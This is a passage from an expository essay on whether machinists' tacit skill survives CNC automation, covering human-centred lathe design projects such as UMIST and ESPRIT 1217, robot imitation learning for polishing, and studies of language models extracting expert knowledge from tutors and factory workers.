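This is a problem for Scott's distinction between form and content. The tool still cuts the metal in the same way, but the machinist's sense of touch has become much less useful because an instrument detects the same fault. A skill keeps its value only while it is difficult or expensive to build a machine that recognises the fault.

Balconi's finding probably applies best to plants that make large quantities of a uniform product, as steelworks and semiconductor factories usually do. A shop that makes five of each part has less data to interpret and must invent more set-ups. Balconi's longer working paper, *Codification of technological knowledge, firm boundaries and “cognitive” barriers to entry*, accordingly discusses craft and codified knowledge as parts of various manufacturing patterns.

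Some of Braverman's later critics accepted that deskilling happened. *The forces of production, lean production and management* criticises his theory as one-sided but credits the research he inspired with documenting widespread deskilling and harder work.

Studies of the people who run programmable machines can also miss workers who are no longer there. Suppose a firm with 20 machinists on 20 conventional lathes replaces the lathes with eight CNC machines, keeping four of the machinists to run them and two others to write the programs. All six remaining jobs may be highly skilled, and a researcher who examined only those jobs would find no deskilling. But 14 people no longer practise the trade there, and the shop has fewer places where an apprentice could learn it.

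Managers often justified numerical control by pointing to a shortage of skilled machinists. Noble asked why, in that case, firms had shortened or abolished their apprenticeships.

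## Can machines be designed to rely on workers' skill?

Firms usually bought a programmable machine before deciding who would program it. In the early 1980s, a group at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology (UMIST) tried to make that decision while the machine was still being designed. Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer, wanted a flexible manufacturing system "in which operators are not subordinate to machines". He and his colleagues called such a system human-centred, meaning that it keeps using the worker's skill and judgement.

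Rosenbrock liked to use the example of a lamp factory, where one worker repeated a small hand movement every four and a half seconds. He argued that if the engineers had a robot with all of her abilities, they would be ashamed to use it for so little and would redesign the line to get more out of it. This argument appeals to engineers' own idea of waste. It is less persuasive to an employer, who would have to pay for the robot's unused abilities but can hire a person for the same job at an unskilled wage.

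Social scientists joined the project from the start. One of them, Lisl Klein, writes that the engineers took up human-centred design specifically to counter the effect of Taylorism. She also found that many of the general issues between the two professions became practical problems of timing. A psychologist, for example, can hardly judge a screen before somebody has designed it, and by then the engineers may have settled the design of the software behind it.

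### One job on a human-centred lathe

The group concentrated on a CNC lathe. In 1985 its psychologist, Martin Corbett, published guidelines for dividing the work between the operator and the computer. Several of them concern control:

- The operator handles whatever cannot be predicted, such as variation in the metal.
- The computer does nothing that the operator would find surprising.
- The operator never has to watch helplessly while the computer carries out a decision that he can see is wrong.
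- The computer shows the likely consequences of a choice before the operator commits to it.
- The operator can change his way of working without losing the computer's help.

Suppose an operator has to make ten steel rods from 30 mm diameter bar, turning each down to 26 ± 0.05 mm over a length of 200 mm. He enters the shape and chooses the order of the cuts. The computer proposes a cutting speed of 150 m/min and a feed of 0.25 mm per revolution, and the screen shows the tool's path, a cutting time of 30 seconds and a power of 2.5 kW.

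The screen also shows a warning. The chuck grips the rod at one end only, so the tool will bend it. The amount of bending at the free end is

δ = FL³ / (3EI)

where F is the sideways force, L the length, E the stiffness of steel (210,000 newtons per square millimetre) and I a figure that depends on the thickness, πd⁴/64. With a force of 300 newtons, the rod bends away by about 0.1 mm. The tool then cuts too shallowly, and the end of the rod comes out 0.19 mm too thick.

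Halving the force would only halve the error, which would still be too large. The operator decides to support the free end with a centre, a pointed holder that fits into a small hole in the end of the rod. The computer recalculates, and the bending falls to about 0.003 mm. The operator knows that the centre on this lathe gets hot at high speed, so he lowers the rotation speed from 1,592 to 1,200 revolutions per minute. The cut now takes 40 seconds. While it runs, he hears a faint chatter near the middle of the rod and turns down the feed there.

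Afterwards the control stores the shape, the order of the cuts, the lower speed, the change of feed and a note he types, "centre runs hot". The next time somebody makes the rod, the computer offers this version alongside its own calculation. The note records why the speed is only 1,200, so somebody who fits a better centre can see that the limit no longer applies. Otherwise the lower speed might stay in the program for years.

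The UMIST group disagreed about whether the computer should start such a job by filling in a table of cuts, speeds and feeds for the operator to correct, or by giving him an empty table and checking what he entered. They called this the blank table debate. A filled table is quicker and helps a beginner. But people tend to accept figures that are already there, and an operator who does so for a year may lose the practice he needs to spot a bad one. An empty table keeps him in practice but requires a lot of typing, even for simple shafts he has made hundreds of times. Letting the operator choose for each job would fit Corbett's guidelines, although a busy operator would probably choose the filled table most of the time.

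### Showing consequences and leaving the choice

Paul Kidd, an engineer who worked on the same problem, designed a decision support system for skilled machinists. It used knowledge of cutting to work out limits and consequences but left the decision to the machinist, whereas most knowledge-based systems of the 1980s used their rules to reach a decision. In *Agile Manufacturing*, Kidd (1994) later contrasted a "skill oriented" way of designing machine tools with the more common "technology oriented" one, again using the lathe as his example.

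The 46 mm steel shaft illustrates the difference. Suppose a machinist has to make 30 of them. Taylor's tool-life equation, with the constants used earlier (n = 0.25 and C = 400), and the power formula give these figures:

| Cutting speed (m/min) | Time per shaft | Shafts per cutting edge | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 31 seconds | 96 | 2.0 kW |
| 180 | 26 seconds | 55 | 2.4 kW |
| 200 | 24 seconds | 40 | 2.7 kW |
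| 250 | 19 seconds | 20 | 3.3 kW |

At 250 m/min, cutting the batch takes 9.4 minutes, plus two minutes for the machinist to change the edge once. At 200 m/min, it takes 11.8 minutes on one edge. The totals are almost equal, so a program that made the decision itself might sensibly pick 200 m/min to avoid the tool change.

The machinist may remember that the last delivery from this steel supplier was harder than usual. If C is really 360, an edge at 200 m/min lasts for only 26 shafts and fails before the end of the batch. At 180 m/min it lasts for 36. She chooses 180, which takes a little over a minute longer. No rule in the system covers this supplier, and she can act on what she remembers without first explaining it to anyone.

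This kind of system needs less knowledge elicitation than MACHINIST or ITONUS did, because the formulas come from textbooks and the machinist keeps her own rules in her head. This also means that the system preserves none of her knowledge when she retires, unless it also stores her choices.

Operators also have to understand the computer's recommendations. *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors* (Martin, Kivinen and colleagues, 1991) describes computers that calculated the best settings for process plants. An operator might have learned never to let a certain temperature rise above 435 degrees, because coke would build up. The computer would recommend 439 degrees, with a 0.7 percent increase in one flow and a drop of 0.8 bar in a pressure. The combination might be safe, but the operator could not see why and would be blamed if something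 went wrong, so he tended to ignore the computer. The paper recommends simpler calculations that come close to the best result and match the way operators think. This is much easier for a lathe with three or four settings than for a refinery.

### The computer-aided craftsman

Mike Cooley, an engineer and trade unionist who had worked at Lucas Aerospace, made the broadest argument for the human-centred programme. In *Human Centred Systems*, Cooley (1987) argued that the human ability to handle uncertainty makes a system more robust, whereas engineers commonly think a good design reduces uncertainty and count people among its sources. For instance, a machinist who notices a lump on a casting protects the system from a disturbance.

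Cooley was suspicious of the compromise in which the computer does the routine work and the person does the creative part. He thought this repeated Taylor's division of labour inside a single job, since nobody can say in advance when the routine work will need a creative step. Any list that divides tasks between person and machine has this difficulty, including Corbett's guidelines. The invented rod job avoids some of it because the operator can step in at any stage, but only if he has followed the routine work closely enough to know that he should.

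His main example for the shop floor was analogic part programming, which researchers had worked on in the 1970s. The display shows the bar, the clamps and the tool. The machinist turns a crank or moves a joystick, and the tool cuts the bar on the screen. The computer converts these movements into a part program, so the machinist needs no programming language. Cooley called this "part programming by doing". It resembles record-playback, except that the machinist cuts no metal while recording, so the lathe can work on another job. The machinist therefore gets no sound or feel from the cut until the lathe runs the program.

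According to Cooley, large corporations and funding bodies showed little enthusiasm for the idea, for political rather than technical reasons. Other explanations are at least as likely. A joystick suits a simple shaft, but not a turbine blade whose surface a designer has already defined mathematically. Industry also did not object in principle to programming at the machine. In 1981 the Japanese builder Mazak had brought out Mazatrol, a control that prompted the operator for the material and the dimensions of each feature, then worked out the cuts itself.

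In Germany the engineer Peter Brödner developed the idea of the "computer-aided craftsman", a phrase that Martin and colleagues credit to Bryn Jones. Brödner wanted designers to build tools for experts to use instead of programs that imitate experts. He supported workshop-oriented programming, in which the machinist builds a part on the screen from shapes such as steps, grooves and threads, and the machine's control generates the code. Machinists already think of parts in these terms, so they can check the program by looking at it.

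Brödner also favoured "production islands", groups of workers with similar qualifications who plan and make a whole family of parts. This goes beyond the design of any one machine. A lathe that an operator can program is of little use to her if the planning office has scheduled her jobs to the minute.

### ESPRIT Project 1217

The largest attempt to build such a system was Project 1217 of ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme in information technology. It ran for three years in the late 1980s with nine partners in Britain, Denmark and West Germany, and with the Greater London Enterprise Board as coordinator. It dealt with computer-integrated manufacturing, which links design, planning and machining through shared data. The Danish partners worked on design, the Germans on production planning and the British on the machines. At the start of the project's last year, Murphy (1989),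 in *The ESPRIT Project*, described the aim as making the most of human skill in harmony with leading-edge technology.

This required a way to tell whether a design was human-centred. Rauner, Rasmussen and Corbett (1988), in *The Social Shaping of Technology and Work*, proposed judging designs on six dimensions of work: time, freedom of movement, social contact, responsibility, learning and control over stress. They graded each from level 5, the most restrictive, to level 0, the freest. For time, a worker at level 5 follows the rhythm of the machine. At level 1, a group might have 14 days to finish a set of batches and arrange the work itself, including maintenance and repairs. They then wrote scenarios of factories at different levels, because engineers found it hard to picture a design from abstract dimensions.

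The scheme gives engineers and workers something concrete to argue about, but Rauner and colleagues admitted that human-centredness is ultimately subjective. They also reported Rosenbrock's doubts about testing designs with users. Workers in a laboratory do not know the specifications as well as the engineers do, and they are free of the shop's pay system and deadlines. They may also work differently because somebody is studying them. For these reasons, Rauner and colleagues wanted users to take part over several years instead of attending one or two meetings.

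CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, records what the partners built. The system ran on personal computers linked across the factory, and used existing software wherever possible. They demonstrated it at three sites:

- At Rolls-Royce's Leavesden plant, a turning cell had several lathes, overhead handling equipment to load them and a controller for the whole cell.
- At the Selectro factory near Portsmouth, the cable maker BICC set up a small cell for electrical connectors.
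- At the University of Bremen, the partners showed software with which a shop-floor group could do its own basic scheduling, and a module for sketching parts by hand. People could discuss a sketch and change it before sending the data to the design system.

The British work also included a human-centred lathe controller. Ristic, Slatter and colleagues designed a demonstrator turning cell by considering technical and human questions together from the start, as they describe in *A Human-Centred Approach to the Design of Advanced Manufacturing Systems* (1989). They argued that leaving the human questions until later leads to organisational problems that can seriously impair performance.

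The demonstrations proved that such a system could be built and could run. CORDIS states that they "proved" the flexibility and robustness of the approach, but to show that it was better, the partners would have needed to compare it with a conventional cell making the same parts, with similar workers, over a period long enough to include breakdowns and new orders. Six of the partners expected to sell products and services based on the work during 1990, but no widely used control seems to have come out of it, and Rolls-Royce closed Leavesden in the early 1990s. CORDIS also notes that a firm installing such a system for the first time has to make significant changes to its organisation, culture, training and finance, which may have put off more buyers than the technology did.

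### Giving back the sound and the feel

A machinist who programs her own lathe may still work in front of a steel cover that hides and muffles the cut. Böhle and Milkau had warned that this was eroding the senses operators relied on, and German researchers went on to ask whether the controls could make up for it. Their federally funded programme was called CeA, from the German for computer-supported experience-guided work. Böhle and Rose's *CeA* presented it as one of three complementary directions for machine tools in the early 1990s. Another was open control systems, to which other firms could add their own parts. The two complement each other because nobody can fit a new kind of handwheel to a control that accepts only its maker's parts.

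The idea was to design inputs and outputs around what a machinist does. A sensor inside the enclosure can pick up the noise of the cut, which the operator hears through a loudspeaker or headphones. With an electronic handwheel, she can move the tool forwards and backwards along the programmed path and work through a new program at her own speed. A motor in the handwheel can also make it harder to turn as the force on the tool rises.

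Suppose the handwheel pushes back with 1 newton for every 100 newtons at the tool. The shaft's roughing cut takes 800 newtons, so the operator feels 8. When wear raises the force by a fifth, she feels 9.6. People can usually tell two forces apart if they differ by about a tenth, so she should notice. But a finishing cut 0.5 mm deep with a feed of 0.1 mm takes only 100 newtons. The operator feels 1 newton, or 1.2 with a worn tool, and friction in the handwheel would probably hide the difference. The designer has to change the scale for light cuts, and the operator has to learn what each scale means. On a conventional lathe the mechanism itself provided the feel, but here engineers have to decide which part of it to reproduce.

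Martin (1995), in *CeA*, explains why the researchers thought new hardware was necessary. Firms could combine CNC machines with many kinds of work organisation, including programming by skilled workers on the shop floor, but some of these arrangements succeeded despite the technology. The researchers did not want to return to hand-guided machines, and they found that operators were also developing new unwritten knowledge of CNC, such as how a particular control behaves at a sharp corner.

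### Cost, skill shortages and central programming

The simplest objection to programming at the machine is that it stops production. If a lathe costs £40 an hour and the operator takes 45 minutes to write a program, the lost time costs £30, which is £10 per part in a batch of three but 10p per part in a batch of 300. This was a serious problem for early controls because human-centred designers expected the greatest benefit in small batches. Most modern controls let the operator write the next program while the current job is cutting, which removes much of the cost if the current job does not need her full attention.

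Central programming has some advantages however the machine's control is designed. Cutting Tool Engineering's *Human Touch* describes shops where office programmers take dimensions directly from the designer's electronic file and use software to calculate the tool paths. Operators, who may be less skilled than traditional machinists, then load the parts and watch the machines. Nobody has to retype the dimensions, and one programmer can serve many machines. For curved surfaces, there is no practical alternative to central programming. Managers may also like the control it gives them, as Noble argued, but they would have good reason to use it for long runs and complicated parts anyway.

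A human-centred machine also needs a skilled operator. In 2022 about 87 percent of German machine-building firms reported vacancies for skilled workers. Such firms may prefer machines that require less skill. Rauner and colleagues would answer that people learn through work, and that machines which leave nothing to learn make the shortage worse. Both views can be right, because a firm that needs an operator by next month won't be the one to benefit from a better supply of machinists in ten years.

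Evidence of gains is the weakest part of the case for relying on workers' skill. Drawing on work by the sociologist Rainer Schultz-Wild, Böhle and Milkau list many savings they expect from skilled operation. Skilled workers can bridge gaps that would otherwise need expensive automation, repair small faults without waiting for a specialist and fill in for absent colleagues. The reasoning is sensible, but the savings are expected rather than measured. Böhle and Milkau were also unsure whether skilled operation of CNC machines would last.

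One of the few figures comes from a later European project that let operators open design and programming software on the machine's console. On the ICCOC Project's web page, *Integrated CAD/CAM Operations into CNC-based machines*, a manager at the Italian firm Tecma reports a 60 percent saving in the time spent redoing drawings and programs, and a 20 percent rise in productivity. If productivity means output per hour, the firm's total time for the same output fell by about 17 percent. If the 60 percent saving accounts for all of that, redoing drawings and programs must previously have taken about 28 percent of the firm's working time. That is possible in a shop that makes mostly one-off parts but would be extraordinary in one with long runs. The figures also come from a satisfied customer's testimonial, published by the project itself.

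The design of a machine also does not determine how a firm uses it, as Burnes had found with ordinary CNC machines. Designers can make skilled work possible and convenient, but a manager can still buy a lathe with an excellent shop-floor programming system, lock that part of the control with a password and send down programs from the office.

### Programming at the machine in 2026

Programming at the machine survived, mostly as a commercial feature. In 2026, Mazak, Siemens, Heidenhain and others sell controls that let an operator describe a part by its shapes, watch a simulation of the cut and correct the program at the machine. Some lathes for small workshops also have electronic handwheels, so the operator can turn a single part much as she would on a conventional machine and leave difficult tapers and threads to the computer. Small job shops and toolrooms use these features heavily. Large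 production plants mostly program in the office, and in many shops the office writes the program and the operator adjusts it.

The research aims survived less well. *Erfahrungsgeleitete Arbeit als Leitbild für die Entwicklung und Gestaltung von Produktionssystemen* (Schulze, 2000) still proposed experience-guided work as the model for designing production systems. But in *New trends in the design of human-machine interaction for CNC machines* (2019), Lotti, Villani and colleagues, who worked with woodworking machines, knew of no thorough study of how operators handle and perceive their controls. They concluded that most current interfaces had several limitations as a result, although the machines still needed an expert operator. German researchers have since begun to study this. For *Der Regelkreis der Bedienbarkeit*, Lange, Moritz and colleagues interviewed and observed developers, trainers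 and operators to find out what makes a machine tool easy or hard to use.

Newer assistance systems put instructions on a tablet beside the machine, or lay a drawing of the hidden tool over the window in the machine's cover. Software firms also sell assistants that propose a whole machining plan for a programmer to accept or edit. Such a plan is like the filled table in the UMIST debate, but contains far more. Checking 200 proposed cuts takes more concentration than checking three, so the old worry that people will accept whatever is proposed has become more serious.

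Other engineers want to give the machine the worker's feel. In *Auf der Suche nach der autonomen, fühlenden Maschine*, an interview with Albisser, Berend Denkena, who heads a machine-tool institute in Hanover, describes a "feeling machine". Sensors built into its structure measure the cutting forces, as a worker would sense them with his hands, and the machine adjusts its settings in response. A force-reflecting handwheel needs much the same hardware, so a designer can send the force signal to the operator's hand, the feed motor or both.

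## Can machine learning capture skills that workers cannot describe?

A machine that measures cutting forces also needs a way to respond to them. An engineer can write a rule, as the builders of the fuzzy kiln controller did, or record how skilled workers respond to the same forces and have a program imitate them, so that nobody has to put the skill into words. The second method is a form of machine learning, in which a program adjusts the numbers in a general formula until its output matches a set of examples.

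The fitted program runs without the worker who supplied the examples, so it formalises some of what the worker knew. But it contains no rule that anyone could read, which makes it harder to correct. An engineer can add a condition to a chatter rule that leaves out worn tools, but if a fitted program responds badly to worn tools, she usually has to collect more examples and fit it again.

### Polanyi's paradox

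In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the problem that programmers cannot write out the steps of a task that people can do but cannot explain. Autor thought this helped to explain why computers had replaced many people in clerical and repetitive production work, which follows explicit steps, but fewer in jobs that need judgement or dexterity, such as management and cleaning.

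He described two ways around the paradox. Engineers can simplify the machine's surroundings until it needs little skill, as the breadmaker's designers did, or use machine learning to infer from examples the rules that people follow without knowing them. In 2014 he found the results of machine learning uneven. It has improved greatly since then, but it still depends on what the examples contain.

### Learning from demonstration

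Engineers who teach robots with examples call the method learning from demonstration, or imitation learning. A person does the job, by hand or by steering the robot, while a computer records two things many times a second. One is the observation, such as camera images, forces and the position of the tool. The other is the action that the person took. The computer then fits a policy, which is a function that takes an observation and returns an action. In the simplest version, it searches for the policy π that makes

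Σ (aᵢ − π(oᵢ))²

as small as possible, where oᵢ is one recorded observation and aᵢ is the action that went with it. The robot then runs the policy by measuring, acting and measuring again until the job is done.

The observations have to include whatever the person was responding to. Suppose a machinist uses a feed of 0.20 mm per revolution, but lowers it to 0.15 mm when she hears chatter, which happens in a quarter of her cuts. If the computer records the position of the tool but not the sound, the two situations look the same in the data. The policy with the smallest squared error then always uses the average feed, 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.19 mm. The machinist never uses that feed, because it is needlessly slow for a quiet cut and too fast for one with chatter.

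A policy can also drift into situations that the person never demonstrated. A robot that places a tool slightly too far to the left sees a slightly unfamiliar picture, so its next action is likely to be a little worse, and so on. Suppose it has a chance ε of going wrong at each step and, in the worst case, never gets back to a familiar situation. Over a job of T steps, the expected number of steps it spends lost is roughly

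εT² / 2

If ε, the chance of a mistake at each step, is 0.001 and the robot never recovers from a mistake, it gets an average of about 5 steps wrong in a 100-step job and about 19 in a 200-step job. Doubling the length of the job therefore nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps. If the robot recovered at once from each mistake, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

One remedy is for the person to show the right action in the situations the robot has reached, and to add these corrections to the examples. Another is for the policy to choose several movements at a time, so that it makes fewer decisions that could go wrong. Engineers can also choose demonstrations that cover the whole range of conditions. *DecompGrind* (2026) compared two robot-grinding policies. One learned from two simple workpieces that covered the smallest and largest contact areas the robot would meet, and the other learned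 from a single workpiece of the kind the robot was meant to grind. On a new part, the policy trained on the single workpiece pressed so hard that the grinding stopped, while the other finished the job within the force limit.

### Polishing a spacecraft cabin

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a Chinese team that included engineers from a spacecraft manufacturing institute in Shanghai, describe a larger experiment in *Stage-Aware and Roughness-Constrained Diffusion Policy for Multi-Stage Robotic Polishing*. They taught a two-armed robot to finish parts of a spacecraft cabin. For the outer coating, the robot had to steady the cabin with one arm, polish round a square hole and then a circular one, pick up a vacuum cleaner and remove the dust. An operator first did the job by controlling the robot remotely, while the system recorded camera images, arm positions, contact force and tool state. The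 recordings were also labelled with the stages of the work.

Ke and colleagues started with a diffusion policy, which refines random numbers in steps into a sequence of movements like those in the demonstrations. They expected two difficulties. A hole edge can look much the same before and after polishing, so a picture alone may not show whether to polish or to vacuum. The randomness can also let the force and feed speed drift into combinations that leave a poor surface.

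They therefore made two additions. One part of the system estimates the current stage from the recent history of images and forces. Another applies a formula for the roughness of the surface, which for the coating was

R = F^(−0.16) × n^(−0.28) × v^0.33

Here F is the contact force, n the rotation speed of the tool and v the feed speed, each scaled to a reference value. If the policy raises the feed speed by 20 percent, the roughness rises by about 6 percent, and the robot has to press about 46 percent harder to cancel the effect. While the policy refines its movements, the formula shifts the force and the feed speed towards combinations that should give the required roughness.

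Ke and colleagues compared this system with three others in 24 trials per method on each of two jobs, the outer coating and the surfaces inside the cabin.

| Method | Coating: subtasks done | Coating: moved to next stage correctly | Inside: subtasks done | Inside: moved to next stage correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion policy | 75% | 12% | 73% | 14% |
| Policy organised into stages | 50% | 66% | 54% | 68% |
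| Policy that adapts how stiffly the arm holds the tool | 81% | 11% | 86% | 11% |
| Ke and colleagues' system | 94% | 88% | 91% | 83% |
| Operator by remote control | 98% | not reported | 98% | not reported |

The plain diffusion policy reached the vacuum cleaner only when the researchers prompted it, so its 75 percent overstates what it could do alone.

They then removed parts of their system and tested it 18 times on a shorter version of each job. Without the roughness formula, successes fell from 17 to 12 on the coating and from 17 to 13 inside the cabin. Without the stage estimates, the robot still did the individual subtasks about as well, but it moved on correctly in only 1 of 18 trials instead of 16. These are small samples from one laboratory setup, but both jobs showed the same pattern.

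The robot acquired some somatic knowledge, such as how to keep steady contact along an edge, without anyone having to describe it. But much of its success came from the formula and the stage labels, which people had written down. The engineers also fixed the rotation speed for each job and scripted the movements of the robot's fingers. A target roughness replaced any judgement of whether the surface was good enough.

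### Recording polishers and machinists

In Ke and colleagues' study, the operator worked through a robot that had to take over the same job. Researchers have also recorded people at computer-controlled machines, where much of the skill lies in choosing settings rather than moving the tool. Around 2018 a group from the universities of Huddersfield and Nottingham tried this with people who polish precision surfaces, such as lenses and replacement joints. The group worried that skilled polishers were retiring and taking their knowledge with them, according to *Capturing craft expertise in an AI system*, a report by Connected Everything, the British research network that supported the work.

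Three machinists each polished a shallow glass dish 110 mm across and about 6 mm deep, thinking aloud as they worked. The researchers logged each operation, its settings and duration, and the tools used. They called tool paths and speeds "hard" knowledge, which a computer can record directly. "Soft" knowledge included the choice of polishing pad and additives, what to do about a particular defect and when to stop.

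The group drew flow charts from the logs and marked the steps that depended on the machinists' skill. Walker and Petrovic's slides, *Feasibility of Capturing Crafts-based Knowledge in an AI System*, chart the final polishing stage as a loop. The machinist measures the dish, studies a map of the remaining errors, mounts the dish to within 150 micrometres of centre, polishes it and measures again. If a pass removes less than half of the error, or leaves an unexpected mark, the machinist adjusts the tool or the settings.

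To automate these decisions, the group chose case-based reasoning, in which a program finds the most similar past job and reuses its solution. Each stored case describes the part's size, curvature, material and errors, the settings the machinist chose, and the errors that remained afterwards. Unlike the rule-writing of the 1980s, this method does not require anyone to generalise from the machinist's choices, but somebody still has to define "similar". The usual measure adds up weighted differences between the new part and each old one, so it ranks the old jobs in the same order for every purpose. However, an old job on the same glass may be the best guide to pressure, while a metal dish of the same shape is the best guide to the tool's path. The group concluded that the usual measures were too simple and that it would first need a proper classification of polishing knowledge.

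The machinists were often reluctant to share what they knew. The report therefore recommended logging as much as possible automatically and questioning people only about the reasons for their decisions, their tricks of the trade and how they recovered from errors. In one scenario, the machine would prompt the operator to explain why he had chosen a tool and would not run the next step until he answered. This would record the reason while he still remembered it, but an operator in a hurry could easily give the quickest acceptable answer.

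Much of the soft knowledge in this study was relational. For example, a polisher can name the pad he uses once somebody asks. Knowing when to stop partly meant meeting a written specification, but it would also be collective knowledge if the customer cared about more than the specification. By the end of the project, a robot could load, wash and dry the parts and take them to be measured, but the program to make the machinists' decisions was still only planned.

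A later American study, *Investigating the differences in human behavior between conventional machining and CNC machining* (Jarosz, Chen and Liu, 2023), examined decisions during cutting more closely. It followed one 24-year-old student with three years of machining experience. He wore an eye tracker while he studied the drawing of a small suspension part, and a head-mounted camera while he made the part four times on a manual milling machine and four times on a CNC machine. The researchers then interviewed him.

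The machinist looked mostly at a deep pocket in the part, then asked to make it 0.1 inch (2.5 mm) shallower because the wall beside it would be too thin. On the manual machine he kept changing his plan, and 46, 14 and 50 percent of the operations were new in his second, third and fourth attempts. On the CNC machine he changed about 27 percent of the operations after the first part, then kept the same order of work and adjusted only the feed.

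The machinist adjusted the feed by listening to the cut. The video showed the change, but the researchers learned the reason for it only from the interview. A policy trained on the video alone would have had the same problem as the one that averaged the two feeds. The eye tracker showed which feature worried him, but not whether he was worried about strength, cost or the reach of his tools.

The study shows what such equipment can record, but its only participant was a student, so it does not support conclusions about machinists. Jarosz and colleagues suggested trying the method with more people and using the results in expert systems. By 2025 Jarosz had added a comparison study and a new method of eliciting knowledge. The results had also gone into software for teaching people about manufacturing, so the recordings had been used more for training than for automation.

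### What a model found in tutors' replies

Language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text, can also examine records of what experts did and write guidance in ordinary language, instead of fitting a policy that nobody can read. The best test of this so far comes from mathematics tutoring, not manufacturing.

Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, used real online conversations in which a child in the first five years of school had just made a mistake. For each mistake they had a reply from a novice tutor and one from an expert. An earlier team had interviewed four expert tutors and condensed their reasoning into three steps. Cho and colleagues instead asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the experts' thinking from 320 of the conversations, and it produced a list of eight steps.

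They then gave groups of novices different guidance and kept the answers of 456 participants, who each replied to five new mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for a caring tone. With no guidance, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts on average. The guidance from the interviews cut the gap to 0.43. With the guidance that the model had drawn from the conversations, the novices scored 0.09 points above the experts, a difference too small to distinguish from a tie.

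Nearly all of the advantage of the model's list over the interview-based guidance came from the caring tone. The novice tutors given the model's list were instructed to begin by acknowledging the student's effort and to end with encouragement, and about 60 percent of them opened with something like "Good try". The two kinds of guidance did not differ significantly in usefulness.

This weakens the claim in the title. The expert tutors could certainly have said that they praise a child's effort, and the interview-based steps included encouragement as one of ten options. So the model seems to have found relational knowledge. Its main contribution was to show how much weight the experts gave that knowledge in practice, which an interview can easily miss.

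The scores should also be treated with caution. Eight experienced tutors checked 40 of the replies, and their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71) but less well for usefulness (0.54). In a companion test where GPT-4o wrote the replies, free teaching tips from two university websites did about as well overall as the guidance from the conversations, although the guidance from the conversations led to more useful replies. An older, weaker model did not improve with any of the guidance.

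A tutor's typed reply contains almost everything the student receives, whereas a transcript of a machinist at work leaves out most of the job. The nearest equivalent in a machine shop may be the part program. A shop that keeps both the office's version and the version the machinist corrected at the machine has pairs of replies to the same problem, rather like those of Cho and colleagues' novices and experts. A model could look for patterns in the corrections, such as machinists always lowering the feed where a tool enters a corner. It would still miss corrections made with the override dial, unless the control logs them.

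### Asking employees, and answering them

Language models can also conduct the interviews. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues tested a model on finding out what the columns in a company's data table meant. It questioned one employee, criticised its own description of the table, identified what was missing, and either continued or moved on to someone the employee had recommended. In 864 simulated companies, it recovered 94.9 percent of the knowledge, sometimes without reaching the one specialist who had started with all of it.

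The employees, however, were language models too. The researchers had given them facts stated in words, using a formula for the spread of epidemics to distribute the facts through each company so that different employees knew different columns. The result shows that the program can search an organisation for scattered relational knowledge, but the study did not test it on skills that people cannot put into words, or on employees who would rather keep a trick to themselves, like some of the British polishers.

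*IM-Chat* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines interviews with production data for injection moulding, in which a machine forces melted plastic into a mould. The researchers asked experts which settings they change for each kind of defect and in what order, and checked the answers against technical books and standard troubleshooting charts. The resulting table marks each setting with a plus or a minus. Workers can ask questions in Korean, Vietnamese or Thai, and the system looks for answers in this table, in a 227-page machine manual or on the internet.

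The system answers questions about exact settings using a separate model trained on records from real production. This model takes the temperature and humidity of the factory and of the machine, and proposes 64 combinations of ten settings, such as injection speeds and pressures. Another program picks the combination most likely to produce a good part. The system may use relationships that no operator ever knew, even tacitly, because it learned from the quality of the parts as well as from operators' choices. The table, by contrast, contains relational knowledge from ordinary interviews.

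Lee and colleagues tested the system on 160 prepared questions, and human experts marked the answers out of ten. The version built on GPT-4o averaged 9.2 on questions that needed both the production model and the troubleshooting table, but 5.4 on those that needed the production model and an internet search. When GPT-4o marked the answers to the simpler questions, its marks had almost no relation to the experts' (a correlation of −0.14). This shows why Cho and colleagues needed to check their scores against people, and because they did, it does not invalidate those scores. The marks measure the quality of answers, not whether workers who used the system made fewer bad parts.

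Other engineers store machining knowledge in a knowledge graph, a network of statements such as "this thread requires this drill". *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why a language model might need one, using the example of a model that recommends an 8 mm drill for a ¼-20 thread, which is a quarter of an inch wide with 20 turns to the inch. The usual rule subtracts the distance between turns from the width, which gives 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 inch, or about 5.1 mm. The bolt is only 6.35 mm wide, so an 8 mm hole would be too large to hold it.

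Their program builds the graph automatically from handbooks, data sheets and notes in part programs, then gives the model only the statements it needs for each question. On 155 questions, a small model with the graph was about as accurate as the much larger GPT-4o. The sources were already written, so this is mostly a better way to find formalised knowledge. Graphs made from a firm's old process plans come closer to capturing what its planners know. Hoang and colleagues cite one that cut the time to plan the machining of a shaft from 50–80 minutes to about 15.

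### Collins on language models

None of these systems clearly captured collective tacit knowledge, which Collins considers the hardest kind. He accepts that large language models come much closer than expert systems did, because they learn from what whole societies have written. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins thought they could potentially keep up as human knowledge changes, but that they had no moral compass, since they produced inventions as fluently as facts. A follow-up, *More problems of large language models* (2026), sorts their failures into 13 kinds and attributes most of the trouble to where the models get their information.

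*Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), by Collins and the computer scientist Thorne, is the fullest statement of Collins's current position. It argues that experts develop new knowledge largely by talking in small groups, and only later write some of it down. Language models learn mainly from the writing, so they are weakest where knowledge is newest. Builders of TEA lasers, for example, copied the short lead from colleagues long before anybody wrote about its inductance.

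Collins and Thorne's main example is a paper that criticised the standard way of detecting gravitational waves. Collins sent it to a few physicists in the field, who agreed that it looked professional but decided not to study it. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and the style and subject seemed typical of cranks. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements through years of contact with one another. A program might make similar judgements from statistics about publications, but it would also reject every radical new idea.

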